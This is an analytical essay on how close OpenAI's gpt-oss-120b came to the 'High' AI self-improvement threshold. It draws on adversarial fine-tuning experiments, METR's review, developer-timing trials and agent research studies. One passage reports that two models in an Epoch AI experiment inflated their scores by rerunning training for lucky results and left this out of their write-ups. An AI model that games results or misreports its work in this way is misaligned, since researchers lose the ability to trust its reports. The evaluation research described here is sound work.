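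OpenAI limited its adversarial fine-tuning to biology and cybersecurity, the two categories in which it saw a plausible chance of reaching High. Its paper on the experiments, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), explains in one sentence why OpenAI left out self-improvement. It says that the category is "not close to high capability" and that incremental fine-tuning is unlikely to raise the relevant agentic capabilities substantially. It gives no measurement for either claim.

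OpenAI could reasonably treat AI research differently from biology. It had deliberately held back gpt-oss's biological abilities by filtering its training data and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it would not answer them, and an attacker could unlock abilities that such a test had missed. OpenAI had no similar reason to hold back the model's coding, and it had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. Someone who wanted to make the model better at research engineering would have to add new skills in an area OpenAI had already tried hard to improve.

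### What the cybersecurity experiment suggests

The cybersecurity experiment is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of this argument. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing that role, they took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further:

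1. They collected 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or computer to find a hidden piece of text.
2. They gave the model a terminal and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving the puzzles.
4. They tested it on harder puzzles, written for professionals, and on five simulated computer networks.

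The training made little difference. The model improved slightly on the professional puzzles, but by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and having it choose the best of several next steps. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points.

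Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with cybersecurity, so the reasons for failure matter more here than the scores. The model wasted time on slow commands, formatted tool calls badly, and abandoned promising approaches too early. A research engineer with these habits would also do poorly. The models in the first PaperBench experiments had similar trouble planning their time. If a well-funded attempt at fine-tuning could not correct such weaknesses in one field, OpenAI had some reason to doubt that fine-tuning would correct them in another.

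The evidence is still indirect. The training rewarded the model for solving puzzles, which is different from managing a research project over several days. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that divide work among several agents. Good training tasks are also easier to collect for software than for hacking, since any public bug fix that comes with tests can become a training task.

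### What further training has achieved since

Yuksekgonul and colleagues have since trained gpt-oss-120b to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Engineers at AI companies also write these kernels, and faster ones make AI models cheaper to train and run.

In each of 50 rounds, gpt-oss wrote 512 candidate programs, and the researchers measured how quickly each correct one ran. They then adjusted the model to make its best solutions more likely and let later attempts build on promising earlier ones. A full run cost about $500. The table gives running times in microseconds for an operation used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The middle column shows the best of 25,600 programs that gpt-oss wrote without further training, the same number that the trained model wrote.

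| Processor | Best human entry | gpt-oss-120b, no further training | gpt-oss-120b, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,038.9 | 3,254.9 | 914.2 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 4,902.0 | 1,555.7 |

Training cut the running time on an H100 by a factor of more than four, and the trained model beat the best human entry on all four processors. A budget of $1 million, the low end of what Wallace and colleagues allowed their attacker, would pay for about 2,000 such runs. Incremental fine-tuning thus produced a large gain on real research engineering, and OpenAI's one-sentence explanation does not suggest that this was possible.

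The gain is narrow, however, because the method trains the model for one problem at a time and needs a numerical score to optimise. gpt-oss did not have to find the problem, plan a project or work in a large codebase, so the result is weak evidence about the agentic capabilities OpenAI had in mind. In a second kernel competition, training again helped, but the results were not significantly better than the top human entry. The competitions' organisers, who reviewed the AlphaFold kernels, also warned that the kernels' use of less precise numbers could cause problems in full-scale use.

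For agentic software work, the published gains come from other open models. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects several earlier results on SWE-bench Verified, including one in which training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 14.3% to 40.2%. gpt-oss-120b started from 62.4%, so it had less to gain from similar training.

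Later work reached higher scores. A 32-billion-parameter model in *SWE-Master* (2026) solved 61.4% of the tasks with one attempt each and 70.8% with up to eight. *SWE-TRACE* reports 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model, or 71.2% with extra computation during the test. Both models are about a quarter of the size of gpt-oss-120b, but outsiders trained them to roughly its level. With the extra attempts or computation, they slightly exceeded the 69.1% that OpenAI reported for o3. These studies include gpt-oss only for comparison, so they do not show how much it would have improved with the same training.

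Stronger models can also serve as teachers. The gain from 14.3% to 40.2% came partly from training on a more capable model's outputs. Wallace and colleagues had no success with this method in cybersecurity, but their teacher was a precursor to o3, and much better models have appeared since.

None of this brings gpt-oss-120b close to High as OpenAI has applied the term. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that all three GPT-5.6 models were below High for self-improvement in July 2026, though OpenAI treated them as High for biology and cybersecurity. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a time horizon about 16 times as long as gpt-oss-120b's, even by METR's lower estimate. If OpenAI used the same standard in both years, fine-tuning would have had to make gpt-oss better than a flagship model released eleven months later for it to reach High. This comparison supports "not close" much more strongly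 than anything OpenAI published in August 2025.

### METR's review and the unpublished thresholds

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI used the same standard, because it has not said what scores would indicate High capability in self-improvement. An outside review of the gpt-oss experiments pointed out a similar problem in biology.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its fine-tuning methods. METR says its review was intentionally narrow. It covered the biology and cybersecurity experiments but not self-improvement, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. The first materials it received included transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on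 that model before gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

METR made 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. The changes included more training data on correcting laboratory protocols and a new test of that skill. They probably made the biology results more reliable, but they provide no evidence about AI research.

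In one of its urgent requests, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model is High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it fixed them before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. METR counted the request as only partly met.

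The missing criteria matter because scores alone do not determine a verdict. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI still placed it below High. For self-improvement, readers don't know the indicative thresholds for the three tests, or whether a model would have to cross one or all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b would have been within three points of a 65% threshold but far below a 95% one. OpenAI could publish its criteria without revealing any private test questions.

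### A threshold written for OpenAI's own staff

The High threshold covers only the effect on OpenAI's own researchers, but much of an open-weight model's effect will be at other companies, universities and government laboratories. Some may gain more than OpenAI's staff would, since they can adapt the model to their own code and may have fewer skilled engineers, while others may gain less because they lack the hardware to run the experiments it suggests. OpenAI cannot directly observe either case. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

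Security controls, the required safeguard, are just as poorly suited to published weights. The extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity would not help much either, because people who have the weights can often remove them. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that society might have to prepare for dangerous open models in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but an equivalent precaution against faster AI research is hard to identify.

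Since the only effective response to a High rating is to withhold the weights, a company that wants to release them has a strong incentive to rate the model below High. There is no sign that this incentive affected OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss, but it makes the secrecy about thresholds harder to defend.

A more useful question for an open-weight model is how much it adds to the open models people already have. For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that the release was unlikely to advance biological capabilities significantly. It reported no such comparison for AI research. METR's time horizon for gpt-oss-120b was only 11 minutes longer than DeepSeek R1-0528's, which suggests that the difference in AI research was small too. OpenAI could have checked this by running SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench on the same three rivals.

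## How much research automation the scores measure

OpenAI's three tests count finished tasks, while the High threshold concerns how much more OpenAI's researchers achieve with a model than they did in 2024. A high score may not mean a large gain in research output, because coding is only part of research and people have to describe each task and check the result. Better evidence about output comes from timing people at work, giving AI agents whole research questions, and looking at how AI companies use agents themselves. The main studies of this kind did not include gpt-oss-120b, but they used models of similar or much greater ability.

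### What research consists of

The table divides an invented research project into six steps and lists the tests in the gpt-oss card that relate to each one. In the project, a team at an AI company suspects that its training data contains too many near-identical documents and investigates.

| Step | In the example | Tests that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that duplicates deserve a month's work | None |
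| Designing experiments | Planning to train small models with and without the duplicates | PaperBench, in part |
| Writing code | Writing a program that removes near-copies | All three |
| Running jobs | Training the models and restarting runs after a machine fails | PaperBench, on a small scale |
| Diagnosing failures | Finding out why the cleaned data made a model worse at programming | SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench, in part |
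| Judging results | Deciding whether a gain of 0.3% is real and would hold in a larger model | PaperBench, in part |

In the example, the failure might have happened because the program deleted thousands of unrelated code files as copies when they only began with the same licence text. Nobody would have filed a bug report about this. Diagnosis is easier in SWE-bench Verified because a user has already described the symptom, and a task in OpenAI PRs starts after someone has decided what to change. PaperBench covers the most steps, but the model gets the list of experiments and their expected results from the paper.

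Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a much longer list of research tasks, with more than sixty in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, describes about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries for computer scientists are too broad to be much use here. Epoch AI rated each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but the list helps show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score leaves out. One of its examples is coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

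### From finished tasks to saved time

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time, so a ten-week project includes four weeks of it. If a model makes coding three times faster, those four weeks shrink to one and a third, and the project takes seven and a third weeks. In general, if coding is a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

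With the numbers above, that is

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/3} \approx 1.36.$$

Even if coding became instant, six weeks of other work would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The 40% is only an illustration, and the limit depends heavily on it. The limit would be 1.25 if coding took 20% of the time and 3.3 if it took 70%. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another, the model doesn't affect the other steps, and the project needs the same code as before. If reviewing the model's code adds half a week, for example, the speed-up falls from 1.36 to 1.28. If the model also helps to analyse the results, the limit rises. And when code takes less time to write, researchers may write more of it, such as a data-inspection tool that nobody would previously have spent three days writing.

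The three tests do not supply the coding speed-up that the formula needs. They mostly report how often a model succeeds. To get from one to the other, suppose a researcher hands every coding task to the model and does the task by hand if the model fails. Let *c* be the time spent describing the task and checking the answer, as a share of the time the task takes by hand, and let *p* be the model's success rate. An average task then takes

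$$c + (1 - p)$$

of its former time, so the model saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*. The next table puts this into the formula for the whole project, again with coding at 40%.

| Coding tasks solved | Whole-project speed-up if *c* is 20% | Whole-project speed-up if *c* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 62% | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.47 | 1.25 |

gpt-oss-120b scored about 37% on OpenAI PRs, by estimate, and 62% on SWE-bench Verified. If everyday coding at OpenAI resembled those tasks, the model would have made research up to a fifth faster, or slightly slower if its work took long to check. The cost of checking matters about as much as the score. A perfect model whose answers take half the usual time to check is barely more useful than a 62% model whose answers take a fifth.

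The speed-up from a human assistant suggests where High might lie on this scale. If an engineer took over all the coding, the researcher would spend six weeks on each project instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.67. The engineer would be busy for four of those six weeks. An engineer who could also share the rest of the work would bring the speed-up closer to 2, though managing an assistant takes time. On these assumptions, a model that only writes code would have to be almost flawless and need almost no supervision to match the engineer.

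An agent that works in the background can increase a researcher's output without shortening any project. Suppose it takes the full four weeks to write the code but needs only two days of the researcher's attention. The project still takes ten weeks, but it requires only 6.4 weeks of attention. The researcher can use the remaining time to start another project, and so finishes about 1.56 times as many. This would count towards High, which is about output. It would count less towards the late sign of Critical, which is about how soon the next generation of models arrives, if each project has to wait for the previous one's results.

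Running more agents does not raise the limit of 1.67 as long as people do the other 60% of the work themselves, but it could change how they do that work. A team that can easily try 20 ways of removing duplicates doesn't have to think as hard about which two to try. The team still needs the computing power for 20 experiments, and someone has to interpret the results.

### Timing developers

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to see how much time AI tools save. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

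The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). By the calculation above, the developers spent more time prompting, waiting and checking than the models saved them.

This trial is unusually relevant to gpt-oss because the models involved included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved 62.3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified without a custom scaffold, almost exactly gpt-oss-120b's score. A model at that level could fix most of the benchmark's bugs and still slow down people who knew their code well. It might have helped more with unfamiliar code, where an experienced developer has less of an advantage, so the result doesn't mean that gpt-oss would have slowed down OpenAI's researchers. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model scoring 62% would save them 62% of their time, or any time.

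In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers, a speed-up of about 1.2, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

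METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, which excludes the cases where AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these selection effects worse. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

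METR has since run a pilot experiment that gave everyone the same task, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

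This is much closer to research engineering than fixing bugs in open-source software is. But the pilot used a single task with an obvious measure of success, so it leaves out most of the judgement in a research project. It also compares two models with each other, whereas applying the High threshold would require METR to compare people using Fable 5 with people working as they did in 2024. That gap is probably larger than 1.8.

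### More code and more research

Companies that adopt AI tools can produce much more code without a matching increase in finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million records of coding activity, project tickets and calendar events from 718 firms. Coding became more productive, but the gains only partly carried through to software output. Code review was the bottleneck when firms used AI agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Most of these firms presumably do no AI research, but a research team also has to review its agents' code.

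A METR researcher made a more optimistic estimate using a figure that Anthropic published about its own staff (Kwa 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output, provided that each line of code was as useful as before and the code was no wordier. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

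A doubling can exceed the limit of 1.67 because that limit assumes a fixed amount of code per project, which means Anthropic's code output could have grown by at most that factor. A reply to Kwa makes the same point assuming that coding is half of the work, so code output could at most double. Anthropic's output grew eightfold, so its researchers must be writing far more code for each piece of research. The line count alone doesn't show whether the extra code is valuable. If it is, the simple formula underestimates the gain, but if much of it is padding or experiments that nobody needed, Kwa's estimate is too high.

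Researchers' own answers about how much AI helps them are simpler to collect but hard to interpret. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a person's team or managers would find valuable). Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has gained a lot of speed, but little value if nobody needed the chart. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

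### Giving agents a whole research question

Another approach is to test how far agents get without people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with web access, graphics processors and $3,000 of model usage. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

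They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments, repairing rented processors that kept crashing, and typesetting complete papers. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents did badly at designing experiments and judging results. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them synthetic or chosen by hand, and quickly abandoned the most ambitious ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons as the human experts later did, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished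 with more than half of their model budget unused.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They did not have people attempt the questions in six days. Papers written that quickly by people might also have been rejected, since the original authors had spent months on the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on this kind of open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score.

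The rejections also don't show that Opus 4.8 was below the High threshold, which describes an assistant to a researcher. A human engineer who did all the engineering unaided could be a very good assistant even if somebody else chose the experiments.

Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way to train a model, a goal with a clear score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The agents had to improve on a strong existing method of post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from large amounts of text. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen it.

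Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who received this work from an assistant would have to check all of it, which could easily take more time than the assistant had saved.

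Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, by building on a partial version of SDPO, but still did not fully solve the task. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye infer that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

The experiment covers only one technique, and the models might have done better with another. It also sets a high standard, since many good research engineers have never invented a training method worth publishing. The result is therefore better evidence about Critical, which requires fully automated research, than about High.

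### Agents in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI is best placed to measure its own researchers' output, and it published some of its data in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a figure of about three agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, research output would have roughly quadrupled. OpenAI does not claim this, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because other parts of the process become bottlenecks.

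The rest of the data shows heavy and growing use. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

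OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's six categories. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, the agents were doing more work in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The speed-up limit of 1.67 applies only while AI speeds up coding and nothing else. Once agents also monitor runs and diagnose failures, the limit rises, and choosing questions takes up a growing share of the researchers' remaining work.

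Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's account has no comparison group, so readers cannot tell how much the same researchers would have done without agents. The company reports only a broad internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

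METR, an outside evaluator, had closer access at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### OpenAI's later verdicts

In later system cards, OpenAI replaced OpenAI PRs with Monorepo-Bench and dropped PaperBench, but it still placed GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and, in July 2026, the three GPT-5.6 models below High. That month it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the system card did not mention this. By September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction,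 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is presumably less help than a strong mid-career engineer, so this does not contradict the earlier ratings. But OpenAI gave no figure in September for how much faster its researchers work overall, which is what the High threshold depends on.

### Rereading the 2025 scores

Models have since come close to the maximum score on tests like those in the gpt-oss card, but they still have clear weaknesses as researchers and employees. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could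 fully automate AI research and development.

OpenAI's tests therefore topped out at a lower level of ability than their scores suggested. gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. Later models closed the remaining gap, and OpenAI still placed GPT-5.6 Sol below High, so 62.4% didn't mean that gpt-oss-120b was more than halfway to matching a research engineer. Strong models can also get similar scores despite large differences in ability. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 would both do well on a set of small bug fixes, but people working with Fable 5 needed only a little over half as long on METR's fixed task as people working with Opus 4.6.

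The tests did measure something important. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and most predicted that a system able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate their field. They also expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. Both predictions have held up fairly well. Agents now do much of the coding at OpenAI, and the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could do the engineering but not the research.

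The comparison with later models depends on where OpenAI places the High threshold. If OpenAI has been slow to recognise High capability, GPT-5.6 Sol may already have reached it, and its rating would be weaker evidence about gpt-oss-120b. METR's 2025 trial doesn't have this problem, because it measured people's time directly. Developers in that trial worked more slowly when they had access to a model with almost the same SWE-bench Verified score as gpt-oss-120b.
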